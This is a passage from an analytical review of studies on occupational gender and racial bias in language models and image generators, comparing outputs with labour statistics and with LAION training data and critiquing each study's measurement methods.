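After each answer, the researchers asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person instead. Three of the four models usually answered yes. One of these three had at first given a single definite answer more than 99 per cent of the time, but called the sentence ambiguous in over 80 per cent of its follow-up replies. The fourth model answered 72 per cent of the time that its first answer was the only possible one.

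Many of the replies included a reason, and more than a fifth appealed to grammar. In one pair of sentences, a teaching assistant reminds a professor that "he" or "she" can't go home until the grading is done. The model chose the professor for "he" and the teaching assistant for "she". It explained both choices by saying that the pronoun refers to the closest noun, although the closest noun is "professor" in both sentences.

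Only about 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations openly mentioned the pronoun's gender, the one thing that had changed, for example by claiming that the nurse was the only female person in the sentence. Kotek and colleagues call the other explanations rationalizations. That is fair for the false claims about grammar, but the researchers had asked whether another reading was possible, not why the model had chosen its answer, so a reply that didn't mention gender may simply have answered the question. The comparison between pronouns is much better evidence of what influenced the models than their explanations are.

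### A best guess repeated a thousand times

Suppose a language model assigns a 70 per cent probability to "the nurse" and 30 per cent to "the doctor". If the program picks answers at random according to these probabilities, about 700 of 1,000 answers will be "the nurse". If it always picks the more likely answer, all 1,000 will be. Always picking the more likely answer therefore makes a moderate skew in the probabilities look extreme.

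Kirk and colleagues used the first kind of procedure, and an appendix to their paper shows how much their results depend on it. They varied GPT-2's temperature, which controls how strongly the program favours the most likely words. At the default of 1.0, a thousand completions about men included 228 different jobs, and a thousand about women included 250. At 0.1, the completions included one job for men and two for women.

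The chat models that Kotek and colleagues tested behaved more like the second kind, since they nearly always repeated their answers. The researchers also asked for a single answer rather than a range of possible workers. Someone who knew the labour statistics perfectly, and scored a point for each correct guess, should choose the nurse every time the pronoun is "she". So we can't infer from how often a model names the nurse whether its estimate of the share of nurses who are women is 60 or 99 per cent.

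A forced choice can still do harm because users see the answer but not its probability. A model that always picks the woman as the nurse will be wrong about every female doctor in such sentences, even if its information about the workforce is accurate. The fault is in how the model handles uncertainty, and the remedy is for it to point out the ambiguity.

The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Neither study ran both tests on the same model, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the tests and how much from the models. Unlike the chat models, GPT-2 had not gone through post-training.

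Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) combined parts of both designs in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*. They asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to begin a story about a character with a given job. They collected 75 stories for each of 106 jobs and inferred the character's gender from the name. They then compared the results with labour statistics and with the ratings Kotek and colleagues had used.

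In all ten models, as in the 2023 study, the order of the jobs was closer to people's ratings than to the labour statistics. For GPT-4o the difference was small, with a Kendall's tau of 0.57 for the ratings and 0.54 for the statistics. The shares themselves were very different from both. Women's share of the characters was on average 14 to 29 percentage points higher than in the labour statistics, depending on the model. Women made up at least 80 per cent of the characters in 35 of the jobs, while men did so in only five. This looks mainly like a uniform shift towards women, which a comparison of rankings would not show.

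Chen and colleagues also tried the largest version of GPT-2, and 82 per cent of its characters were men. Kirk and colleagues had used the smallest version, so the results aren't directly comparable. But they show why it matters that the 2021 study fixed the number of men and women in advance, because a model can reflect fairly accurately which jobs women do and still write mostly about men.

### Pronoun tests in 2025 and 2026

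Forced choices have continued to produce extreme results. *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* (Giachino, Rondina and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash in Italian, using pairs of job titles that are the same or nearly the same for men and women. When a sentence mentioned a manager, an assistant and "she", GPT-4o mini chose the assistant 97 per cent of the time and Gemini 100 per cent. Each figure comes from about 300 answers to only ten different prompts, which the researchers submitted 30 times each. The repetition confirms that the models' best guess was stable, but it doesn't mean that Gemini had learned no association between women and management.

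The pronoun did not always change which job the model chose more often. Given a school principal and a teacher, GPT-4o mini chose the teacher 93 per cent of the time for "she" and 68 per cent of the time for "he".

Stereotypes influence models much less when a sentence has a clear answer. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often models chose each WinoBias job for one pronoun than for the other. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the average difference for the smaller of two Llama 3 models was 45.9 percentage points on ambiguous sentences and 5.6 on unambiguous ones. For the larger model, it was 19.6 and 2.8 points. The researchers note that the smaller model's bias runs in the same direction as the labour statistics and suggest that it mirrors the real workforce, but the direction would be the same if the model exaggerated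 the skew.

*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) gives examples in which Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models linked the pronoun to the correct job in an unambiguous WinoBias sentence that went against the stereotype, but usually chose the stereotyped job once the sentence contained language errors. The same errors caused no problem when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. These selected examples don't show how common the effect is, but they fit the idea that models rely on stereotypes when other evidence is weak.

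Some researchers examine the model's probabilities directly, which avoids the problem of repeated best guesses. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On WinoBias sentences, the error of Google's Gemma 2 9B was 7 per cent for male pronouns and 93 per cent for female ones. A model that gave "he" a probability of 93 per cent in every sentence, whatever the job, would produce exactly these figures. That would be a strong preference for men rather than an exaggeration of each job's own skew.

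Tests that sample pronouns can instead show a shift towards women. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, had 22 models continue sentences such as "My friend is a doctor" for 40 jobs held mostly by men and 40 held mostly by women. Claude Sonnet 4 used "she" for 72 per cent of the friends, "he" for 26 per cent and "they" for 2 per cent. If a model exaggerated both sets of jobs equally, its total would stay near an even split, so 72 per cent suggests a shift towards women. The fairly balanced totals of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 3 don't show that these models were free of stereotypes, because a model that made every mechanic a man and every nurse a woman would also have a balanced total.

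The same model can also give different results on different tasks. According to *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), models match a country's gender patterns when asked about them, but skew towards men when they generate media in the local language. A model can therefore describe accurately who does a job without reflecting that pattern when it invents a worker.

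## Image generators compared with labour statistics, 2023 to 2026

Image generators are easy to compare with labour statistics because a realistic picture of a person nearly always suggests a gender, whereas a sentence can leave it open. Most audits that make this comparison conclude that the generators exaggerate the skews in the workforce. That conclusion holds fairly well for jobs held mostly by men. For jobs held mostly by women, several audits found the opposite, with a smaller share of women in the images than in the workforce.

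### The first audits

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the prompt "A photo of the face of", followed by one of ten jobs. They generated 100 images for each job and compared them with BLS figures for 2021. All the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants in the images counted as female. Ninety-nine per cent of the software developers counted as White, compared with 56 per cent of real software developers.

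These labels came from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The researchers took photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race, used CLIP to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, and averaged the lists for each group. Each generated face then received the label of the group with the nearest average. A face only slightly nearer to the White average than to the Asian one counted entirely as White, so a set of ambiguous faces could produce a figure close to 100 per cent. CLIP is also a component of Stable Diffusion, and the researchers stress that their labels show how the model represents a face, not what anyone's race or gender is. They set out to present striking cases, so their ten jobs can't show how common such extremes are.

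Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass of Bloomberg labelled the gender of AI-generated faces by eye. FlowingData praised their chart comparing the images with reality in *Generative AI exaggerates stereotypes* (2023). According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Stable Biases*, they had Stable Diffusion generate 300 faces for each of 14 jobs, seven high-paying and seven low-paying. Women made up 3 per cent of the generated judges, compared with 34 per cent of judges in the United States, and 7 per cent of the generated doctors, compared with 39 per cent of real ones. Only one image of an engineer showed a woman.

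Women's share was higher in the images than in the workforce for only four of the 14 jobs: cashier, dishwasher, housekeeper and social worker. Teaching was not among them, although most teachers are women. The Bloomberg figures therefore show that the images tended strongly to underrepresent women in prestigious jobs and exaggerated female majorities in some low-paying ones.

### Too few women, even in women's jobs

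With only 10 or 14 jobs, it is hard to tell exaggeration from a general shift towards men. *Stable Bias* (2023), by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, covered 146 jobs and three systems: Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The prompt was "Photo portrait of a", followed by the job. The study had 210 images from each system for laboratory technicians, for example.

Luccioni and colleagues generated 2,040 images from prompts that named a gender, an ethnicity or both, and sorted them into 24 clusters by visual similarity. They then matched each picture of a worker to the nearest cluster, to avoid having a program assign a gender to invented people. A picture counted as resembling images of women if "woman" was one of the two most common gender terms in the prompts behind its cluster.

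They ranked the jobs by women's share of the US workforce and divided them into fifths:

| Jobs, by share of women | Women in the workforce (%) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Highest fifth | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

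Women's share fell in both the middle and highest fifths for all three systems, whereas exaggeration alone would have left it near 47 per cent in the middle fifth and raised it above 87 per cent in the highest. The pattern is mostly a shift towards men, which was mild at the two ends for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and very large for DALL-E 2, where it reversed the female majority in the fourth fifth. The first two rows for Stable Diffusion 2, read alone, would wrongly suggest that the system exaggerates any existing skew.

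The clusters are an imperfect measure, because a cluster dominated by prompts for women also contains some other people. Luccioni and colleagues therefore also used a program to caption each picture, and counted words such as "woman" and "man". Of the captions with a gendered word, 38 per cent described women for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33 per cent for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20 per cent for DALL-E 2, compared with an average of 47 per cent women in the workforce. The captions alone would be weak evidence, because the program was trained on COCO, and older programs trained on COCO often described women as men. But the averages of the five rows in the table are almost the same, at 39, 34 and 18 per cent.

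Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024) similarly report in *Bias in Generative AI* that Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 showed a more pronounced bias against women and African Americans than labour statistics or Google's images did.

The result for DALL-E 2 is harder to interpret. OpenAI announced in July 2022 that it had made the system's images of people more diverse, and Bianchi and colleagues did see a range of skin tones and genders when they asked DALL-E for workers. Luccioni and colleagues used the system through a programming interface and couldn't tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts or whether they were reaching the same model every day. Perhaps OpenAI's measures applied to only one way of using the system, but neither study can show whether they did.

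The successor, DALL-E 3, behaved very differently. For *Unveiling Bias*, Cordero, Zhao and colleagues generated 100 images for each of ten occupational prompts, and one researcher labelled them all. Women were 47.5 per cent of the construction workers, compared with about 6 per cent in the workforce; 52.5 per cent of the doctors, compared with 37 per cent; and 61 per cent of the nurses, compared with 88 per cent. All three jobs were closer to an even split in the images than in the workforce. Cordero and colleagues suspect that OpenAI deliberately steered the system away from stereotypes. The study's figures need some care, since the rows for maids and mechanics are identical, which looks like a copying error.

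### Thirteen commercial generators in 2025

In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), Contreras tested 13 image generators from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI. An automated tool wrote 75 prompts that described someone at work without giving a gender, with 25 each for stereotypically male jobs, stereotypically female jobs and jobs with no strong stereotype. In July 2025, each system produced one image per prompt, except that Amazon's two systems refused ten prompts in total, which left 965 images. A language model then classified whether the person in each image was a man, and a human rater agreed with it on 135 of 140 images.

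Men's share of each job in the images had a correlation of .87 with their share in US labour data, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The three groups of jobs were chosen to be far apart, which tends to raise the overall correlation. Within each group it was only .39 to .55. Like the rankings used to test language models, a correlation also can't show whether the images exaggerate real skews.

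The averages are more informative. The table shows the percentage of workers who were men, for the workforce, for all the systems together and for some individual systems:

| Source | Mostly male jobs | Jobs with no strong stereotype | Mostly female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81 | 50 | 17 |
| All 13 systems | 93 | 68 | 22.5 |
| Runway Gen-4 | 96 | 40 | 4 |
| Google Imagen 4 | 96 | 44 | 16 |
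| Google Imagen 4 Fast | 88 | 60 | 24 |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 96 | 88 | 16 |
| Recraft V3 | 100 | 96 | 24 |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 64 | 44 | 37.5 |

In the mostly male jobs, the images contained about 12 percentage points more men than the workforce, a statistically significant difference. In the mostly female jobs, Contreras reports 5.6 points fewer men in the images than in the workforce, which would mean the systems exaggerated the female majority. The sign is probably wrong, because his own averages are 22.5 per cent men in the images and 17 per cent in the workforce. The difference wasn't significant in any case, so the study provides no evidence that the 13 systems, taken together, exaggerate female majorities.

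Men's share rose in all three groups, most of all in the jobs with no strong stereotype, so the main result is again a shift towards men. There may also be some exaggeration. The number of men for each woman about tripled in the mostly male jobs, from 4.3 to 13.3, roughly doubled in the jobs with no strong stereotype, and rose by a factor of only 1.4 in the mostly female jobs. An equally strong shift towards men everywhere would have given similar factors. Comparing group averages is rough, but it suggests that stereotypes strengthened the shift in mostly male jobs and weakened it in mostly female ones.

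Only Gen-4 showed the pattern expected from exaggeration, with clearly fewer men than the workforce in mostly female jobs and more in mostly male ones. Recraft V3 made nearly everyone a man except in mostly female jobs, and Nova Canvas reduced both skews. However, each percentage is based on about 25 images. Gen-4's 4 per cent for men in mostly female jobs is therefore one man, compared with about four at the workforce rate, and chance could produce that difference.

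Contreras also gives each system one amplification score, the average of the percentage change in skew for the male jobs and for the female jobs. Opposite changes can cancel out, so a score near zero doesn't necessarily mean that a system reflects the real skew. Imagen 4 Fast scores 0.6 per cent because its skew grew by about 22 per cent in the male jobs and shrank by about 21 per cent in the female jobs. In both groups, its images showed a higher share of men than the labour statistics. The score excludes jobs with no stereotype, so it isn't affected by Recraft V3's 96 per cent share of men in those jobs.

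Contreras works for the company that sells the evaluation tool, and he has not released the full set of prompts. He is right that the differences between systems show that strong stereotyping is avoidable. He guesses that Amazon rewrites prompts or filters images to make Nova Canvas's output more varied, but the audit tests only the finished images, so it can't confirm this.

### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

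Gupta and Brown tested whether newer versions of the same generator are fairer. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL and 3 Medium to generate images of people in 20 jobs. Each version produced 20 images for each of five wordings per job, making 8,000 images in total. DeepFace labelled 76.4 per cent of them as men. The figure was about 77 per cent for the two oldest versions, 81 per cent for Stable Diffusion XL and 70 per cent for 3 Medium. Among the images of engineers, 96 to 97 per cent showed men.

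Across the 20 jobs, men's average share of the workforce is almost exactly 50 per cent. In the ten jobs chosen as historically male, men were about 95 per cent of the workers in the images and 80 per cent in the BLS figures. In the ten historically female jobs, men were 58 per cent in the images and 19 per cent in the BLS figures. The error is therefore larger in the female jobs, where it runs against the stereotype.

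Sorting individual jobs by the kind of change shows how much their "amplification gap" mixes together:

| Job | Women in the workforce (%) | Women in the images (%) | Change in the skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 16 | 3–4 | Exaggeration |
| Programmer | 22 | 0–3 | Exaggeration |
| Pilot | 9 | 12–20; 2 in version 3 Medium | Smaller; then exaggeration |
| Scientist | 48 | 1–18 | Near balance becomes a large male majority |
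| Nurse | 87 | 58–65 | Smaller |
| Florist | 65 | 31–49 | Reversal |
| Hair stylist | 92 | 30–48 | Reversal |
| Social worker | 82 | 20–29; 55 in version 3 Medium | Reversal; then smaller |
| Teacher | 74 | 17–24; 55 in version 3 Medium | Reversal; then smaller |

Every row would give a negative gap, meaning too few women, except those for pilots in the three older versions. But the models exaggerate the real skew only for engineers and programmers, and, in 3 Medium, for pilots. The largest gaps come from reversals, as with social workers, 82 per cent of whom are women, compared with roughly a fifth of those generated by Stable Diffusion XL.

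The paper's "stereotype score", which is a job's skew, shows the same thing. The averages for the four versions, from oldest to newest, are 28.9, 31.5, 32.5 and 29.1 points. The formula gives about 31 when applied to the BLS shares for the same 20 jobs. The average skew in the images is therefore almost the same as in the workforce, and slightly smaller for two of the four versions. Subtracting one average skew from the other would show almost no amplification, even though far too many of the workers in the images are men.

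How much the newest version improved also depends on the measure. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium restored the female majority in seven of the ten historically female jobs, compared with two to four in the older versions, and its average gap from the workforce was 20 points, the smallest of the four. But it was about as far from an even split as version 1.5, because a female majority also counts as a skew on that measure. Stable Diffusion XL was the worst on both measures, and Gupta and Brown note that it is one of the most widely used.

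Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It gives the gap for social workers in version 2.1 as 62 points, but the shares it quotes, 82 and 22 per cent, differ by 60. The 95 per cent interval around the 76.4 per cent figure runs from 75.1 to 78.7, whereas 8,000 independent images would give about 75.5 to 77.3. The images aren't fully independent either, since the study reused the same 20 random starting points throughout. The claim that models underrepresent women by "20–46pp on average" combines the smallest average for all 20 jobs with the largest average for the female jobs alone. The range for all 20 jobs is 20 to 31 points. None of these inconsistencies changes the direction of the results.

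### Nurses labelled as men

The labels raise a more serious doubt. DeepFace classified 35 to 42 per cent of the nurses in Gupta and Brown's images as men, whichever version produced the images, but people who look at such images report something different.

In *T2IBias*, Sufian, Distante and colleagues (2025) generated 5,000 images with five open models, including a version of Stable Diffusion XL and the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5. Nine people from different backgrounds labelled each image, and the study used the majority label. By this measure, nearly all of Stable Diffusion XL's nurses were women, as were all of the other four models' nurses. The prompt, "A photo of a nurse", was one of the five wordings that Gupta and Brown used. Most of the five models also produced mainly female teachers, whereas DeepFace labelled 76 to 83 per cent of the teachers from the three older Stable Diffusion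 versions as men. The results for social workers conflict in the same way. Bloomberg's reporters, judging by eye, found a larger share of women than in the workforce, while DeepFace found a large male majority.

When people label the images, the results therefore again show exaggeration in both directions. Women are about 87 per cent of nurses and 31 per cent of chief executives in the BLS figures that Gupta and Brown use. In the images that Sufian and colleagues studied, women were at or near 100 per cent of nurses for all five models, but only 3 per cent of chief executives for FLUX.1-dev and none for two other models. However, Sufian and colleagues compared only ten jobs, chosen because people associate them with stereotypes, and had no workforce baseline of their own.

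Classifier error could explain some of the reversals. Suppose that all of Stable Diffusion XL's nurses looked like women and that DeepFace misread 40 per cent of them as men. If it misread women at the same rate in every job and never misread men, the true share of women would be about 52 per cent rather than 31 among the hair stylists, and about 33 per cent rather than 20 among the social workers. This would remove the reversal for hair stylists but not for social workers.

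An error rate that high is hard to reconcile with the authors' check, in which one of them agreed with DeepFace on 48 of 50 randomly chosen images. If DeepFace misread 40 per cent of all women, about eight of the 50 labels should have been wrong. Either the errors are concentrated in certain jobs, such as nursing, or the reviewer accepted the program's answers too readily. A sample of 50 spread over 20 jobs and four versions is too small to reveal errors in particular jobs, so the results for nurses or hair stylists need checking against the images before anyone quotes them.

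The studies' images may also differ. Gupta and Brown generated theirs at 512 by 512 pixels, half the width and height that Stable Diffusion XL was built for, which can distort faces. They also set DeepFace to return a label even when it couldn't find a face. Their prompts asked for someone "at work", which may produce a small figure in a large room, whereas Bianchi and colleagues asked for a face and Luccioni and colleagues for a portrait.

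*BiasIG* (2026) tested eight open models and found the newer ones, including Stable Diffusion XL, relatively balanced between the sexes but poor at racial diversity. The balance between the sexes adds to the doubt about the 81 per cent share of men, although the test had no workforce baseline and a balanced total can hide stereotypes within individual jobs.

The best-supported finding is that image generators underrepresent women in prestigious and technical jobs, which appeared in measurements made with CLIP, DeepFace, a language model and human observers. The reversals in female-dominated jobs have much weaker support. Doubts about DeepFace don't affect the milder shift that Luccioni and colleagues found, because their result doesn't depend on it.

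### Job names, countries and wording

For cleaners, Gupta and Brown used a compromise between the official figures for janitors and maids, and found women's share of the images 26 to 42 points below it. Luccioni and colleagues also used "cleaner", but found women's share 16 to 20 points above their BLS figure. The two teams tested different versions of Stable Diffusion and used different labelling methods, but part of the disagreement may come from the official category each chose.

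The mapping affects the totals less. Gupta and Brown count cleaners among the ten historically female jobs, although women make up less than half of cleaners in their own baseline. Excluding cleaners lowers men's share of the images for these jobs from 57.6 to about 54 per cent, which is still a majority.

Contreras used four language models to find the US figures for each job, mainly in BLS data, and took the median. The models' figures mostly matched, but they could still be wrong. His stereotype groups also don't always fit the US figures. One of the "stereotypically male" jobs is 51.5 per cent men, and one in the group with no strong stereotype is 84 per cent men.

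He also collected worldwide figures, which few other audits have done. Men have a slightly larger share of the mostly male jobs worldwide than in the United States, so the excess of men in the images shrinks from 12 percentage points to 8.5. The images still overrepresent men, but almost a third of the measured exaggeration depends on using American rather than worldwide figures. A company that sells its generator everywhere has no obvious reason to treat the American workforce as the standard.

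Researchers also disagree about how much prompt wording matters. Bianchi and colleagues report similar results from each of the several prompts they tried. Gupta and Brown argue that wording matters a good deal, and more so in newer versions. They found that the standard deviation of men's share of a job across the five wordings averaged 9.6 percentage points in version 1.5 and 13.3 in 3 Medium.

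Much of that variation could be chance. With only 20 images per wording, random differences would give a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points for an evenly split job and about 7 for a job with 90 per cent men. Version 3 Medium has more jobs near an even split, so its results should vary more even if wording had no effect. Reusing the same random starting points complicates the calculation, but the study doesn't establish that newer versions are more sensitive to wording. Testing several wordings is still sensible, if only because one might produce unusual pictures. Bianchi and colleagues had to discard a fifth of their taxi driver images because those images showed taxis without drivers.

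Gupta and Brown also generated all their images at the default guidance strength, which many users change. This setting controls how closely the generator follows the prompt and can affect the mix of people in the images.

### Race

Fewer audits compare the race of people in generated images with workforce data, and the comparison is harder. Bloomberg's reporters averaged the skin colour in each picture and found darker skin more often in images of low-paid workers. They warned that skin tone isn't race, so their figures can't be compared with the official ones. Gupta and Brown report that DeepFace labelled 59 per cent of the faces as White, and they leave the comparison with BLS data to later work.

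Luccioni and colleagues did make the comparison, using clusters in which "Black" was a prominent term. They ranked the jobs again, this time by the share of Black workers, which rises from 4.7 per cent in the lowest fifth to 22.1 per cent in the highest. In Stable Diffusion 1.4's images, the share rose from 6.6 to 16.8 per cent. The model showed too few Black workers in the jobs where they are most common and slightly too many where they are rarest, so the jobs looked more alike than they are. DALL-E 2 almost eliminated the differences, with a share between 3.4 and 5.3 per cent in every fifth. In the highest fifth, its share was about four-fifths lower than the real one.

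Averages across groups of jobs can hide stereotypes about particular jobs. In the official figures that Bianchi and colleagues used, a larger share of cooks than chefs are White. Their generated images reversed this order, showing mostly non-White cooks and mostly White chefs. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and the researchers conclude that the model's output reflects prestige as well as the real proportions. This fits their other examples, in which pilots and software developers were Whiter than in reality and housekeepers less White, but the evidence covers ten jobs and depends on CLIP's labels.

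DALL-E 3 erred in the other direction. Cordero and colleagues found that 29 per cent of its nurses looked White, compared with 80 per cent in the labour statistics, and another 29 per cent looked Asian, compared with about 7 per cent. Part of the gap arises because the labeller counted Middle Eastern people separately, while US labour statistics count them as White. Including them raises the White share of the generated nurses to 39 per cent, still less than half the real figure. The same adjustment raises the White share of the generated doctors from 27 to 48.5 per cent, fairly close to the 56 per cent in the workforce.

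The choice of country for comparison can matter even more for race than for gender. In the images that Sufian and colleagues studied, 95 to 99 per cent of the workers generated by Qwen-Image, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, looked East Asian in every job except politician. This would be close to accurate for the Chinese workforce but is a drastic reversal of US labour statistics. Of the politicians, 98 per cent looked White, which is an exaggeration for the United States and far from accurate for China.

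## Stable Diffusion compared with its own training images

Comparing a generator's images with labour statistics doesn't show whether the generator distorted its training data. Researchers can check this for Stable Diffusion because its training images come from LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images. Seshadri and colleagues compared versions 1.4 and 1.5 with the English-language part of that collection, which holds 2.3 billion image-caption pairs. At first the generator seemed to exaggerate the skews in its data considerably, but about two-thirds of this apparent exaggeration disappeared when the researchers chose training images whose captions resembled their prompts.

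### Sixty-two jobs and four prompts

The study covers 62 jobs, from engineer and chief executive to dietitian and receptionist. The researchers wrote four prompts for each: "A photo of the face of an engineer", "A portrait photo of an engineer", "A photo of an engineer smiling" and "A photo of an engineer at work". With 500 images for each job and prompt, that makes 124,000 images per version.

To find training images, the researchers searched the LAION captions for the name of each job and drew 500 of the results at random. They kept only training and generated images with a single face, and used CLIP to label apparent gender. Seven people labelled 200 of the images, and CLIP's labels matched the majority's on 98 per cent of them. For each job and prompt, the researchers subtracted the skew of the training images from that of the generated ones.

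These labels add to the doubts about the male nurses that Gupta and Brown reported. When the prompt was a nurse at work, CLIP labelled every nurse from version 1.5 as a woman, whereas DeepFace had labelled more than a third of that version's nurses as men. When the same prompt wording was used for other jobs, CLIP labelled 97 per cent of the hairdressers and 85 per cent of the teachers as women.

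Averaged over jobs and prompts, the skew in version 1.4's images was 12.57 percentage points larger than the skew in the training images.

### Captions mention what is unusual

People tend to mention what strikes them as unusual and leave out what they take for granted, which researchers call reporting bias. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) gives the phrase "female doctor" as an example from image captions. The same bias appears in the LAION captions, where a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name indicates the gender of 68 per cent of the female mechanics but only 30 per cent of the male mechanics.

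The prompts in an audit never mention gender, so the training images that match them best are those whose captions don't mention it either. Of every 1,000 mechanics in the training images, 176 are women and 824 are men. Captions mention gender for 68 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men. Removing those images leaves about 56 women and 577 men, so women's share falls to 9 per cent. A generator that had learned this data perfectly would therefore make 9 per cent of its mechanics women when the prompt says only "a mechanic". Compared with the 17.6 per cent in all the training images, it would seem to exaggerate the skew by almost 9 points.

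In the engineer example from Seshadri and colleagues, women make up 25 per cent of engineers in the training images but 10 per cent in the generated ones. The 25 per cent figure averages images whose captions mention gender, where women are 40 per cent of engineers, and images whose captions don't, where they are 10 per cent. Compared with the second group alone, the generated images show no amplification.

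The study's full results are less neat than the example. In the paper's table of individual jobs, women made up 20.6 per cent of the engineers in the training images, but only 0 to 2.6 per cent of those version 1.4 generated, depending on the prompt. Even against a baseline of 10 per cent, the amplification would be at least 7 points. Version 1.5 came close to the example with the face prompt, at 10.6 per cent, but generated fewer than 2 per cent women with the other three prompts.

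Captions are more likely to indicate that someone is a woman in jobs where women are scarce. The researchers found a correlation of −0.46 between women's share of a job's training images and how often the captions do this. The relationship is moderate, and many jobs don't fit it.

### How much of the amplification disappears

The researchers kept the generated images the same and changed the training images used for comparison. They first removed all captions that mentioned gender, 59.5 per cent of the total.

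Captions can also be more detailed than prompts, which name only the job. A caption may mention a "percussion teacher" or describe an athlete drinking water after a workout. The researchers therefore used a language model to find the 500 captions closest in wording and meaning to each prompt. For teachers, this replaced musicians and a yoga teacher with people in classrooms. Finally, they combined the two methods.

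| Training images used as the baseline | Amplification, version 1.4 | Amplification, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions that name the job | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Those without gendered words or names | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Most similar captions, without gendered words or names | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Gendered captions alone account for just under a third of the original figure. Choosing similar captions made a larger difference, perhaps because it also removed indirect clues to gender, such as clothing or a beard.

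Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the search for similar captions may itself be biased. If the language model associates "nurse" with women, it may rank captions about women as closer to a prompt for a nurse. The selected training images would then be more stereotyped, and the amplification would look smaller than it is. The reduction in amplification from the first method is easier to trust because that method doesn't use a language model to measure similarity.

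The amplification that remained depended heavily on the prompt. In version 1.4, the combined method left 1.11 points for the face prompt, 3.06 for people smiling, 4.05 for people at work and 8.72 for portraits. Only the last two were statistically distinguishable from zero. The wording could also change which gender was in the majority. Women were 9 per cent of the attorneys generated by the portrait prompt but 65 per cent of those generated by the prompt for people at work.

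### The captions as prompts

In a further test, the researchers kept the same training images but changed the prompts. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the original captions word for word, generated ten images from each, and compared the results with the pictures the captions came from. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because more than half of the captions stated the person's gender, and the generator matched it 98 per cent of the time. That alone is enough to reproduce most of the gender split in the training data, whichever gender the model tends to show when the caption doesn't state one.

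The captions without gendered words are a better test, and they showed amplification of 2.05 points. This is a sixth of the original figure but three times the result for all the captions, and both results differ significantly from zero. These captions contain more detail than a plain prompt, and the generator had probably seen many of them during training. Seshadri and colleagues describe the test as a lower bound on amplification, which seems right.

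### The jobs that changed direction

All these averages exclude reversals, the jobs whose majority gender switched between the training images and the generated ones. Assistant, author, dentist, painter and supervisor reversed for every prompt in both versions, while other jobs reversed only for some prompts. The paper's figures for individual jobs show that 14 of the 62 reversed with the face prompt in version 1.4. Women were 30 per cent of the surgeons in the training images and 82.5 per cent of the generated ones. Among supervisors, their share fell from 65 to 18 per cent.

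Excluding reversals fits the study's definition of amplification, but it makes the average harder to interpret. A job near an even split counts if its existing skew grows but is excluded if the skew changes direction, so even random changes would tend to look like amplification. For the face prompt and the original training images, the 2017 formula, which counts reversals as reductions, gives an average of about 1 point across all 62 jobs, compared with 10.24 points for the 48 jobs the study kept.

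The exaggeration is still clear in jobs with a large skew. With the face prompt, women's share rose in all 11 jobs where they were more than two-thirds of the people in the training images. It fell in 19 of the 24 jobs where they were less than a third. In jobs nearer the middle, it rose in some and fell in others.

Women's average share across the 62 jobs was 45 per cent in both the training images and the images made with the face prompt, but only 29 per cent in the portraits. Eleven jobs, including pharmacist and psychologist, had female majorities in the training images but male majorities in the portraits. The study's average for amplification excludes all 11, and 34 of the 46 jobs it includes had male majorities in the training images. In those 34 jobs, a general shift towards men looks the same as amplification. Such a shift probably explains part of the 8.72 points that remained with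 the better-matched captions. Luccioni and colleagues also asked Stable Diffusion for portraits and found a shift towards men.

### What a plain prompt still produces

On a poster about the study, Seshadri and colleagues conclude that models match the distribution of their training data "quite well". That reasonably describes how the generator responds to captions like those it was trained on, but not what users get, because most people don't write prompts like LAION captions. Someone who asks Stable Diffusion 1.4 for an engineer, for example, will almost always see a man.

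The right training images to compare against depend on the question. Images whose captions resemble the prompt are the fair comparison for testing whether the generator learned its data accurately. But if we want to know whether people see a more skewed set of engineers than the training collection contains, we should include every engineer in the collection. That comparison does show exaggeration, caused partly by the mismatch between captions and prompts.

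Adding thousands of pictures captioned "female engineer" would raise women's share of the training images, but the generator may learn mainly what to draw when a prompt says "female engineer". It could still draw men when the prompt says only "engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people use. In their engineer example, removing gendered words from every caption would raise women's share of the images whose captions match the prompt "engineer" from 10 to 25 per cent, without adding any pictures. They did not retrain a generator to test the suggestion.

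### Other comparisons with training data

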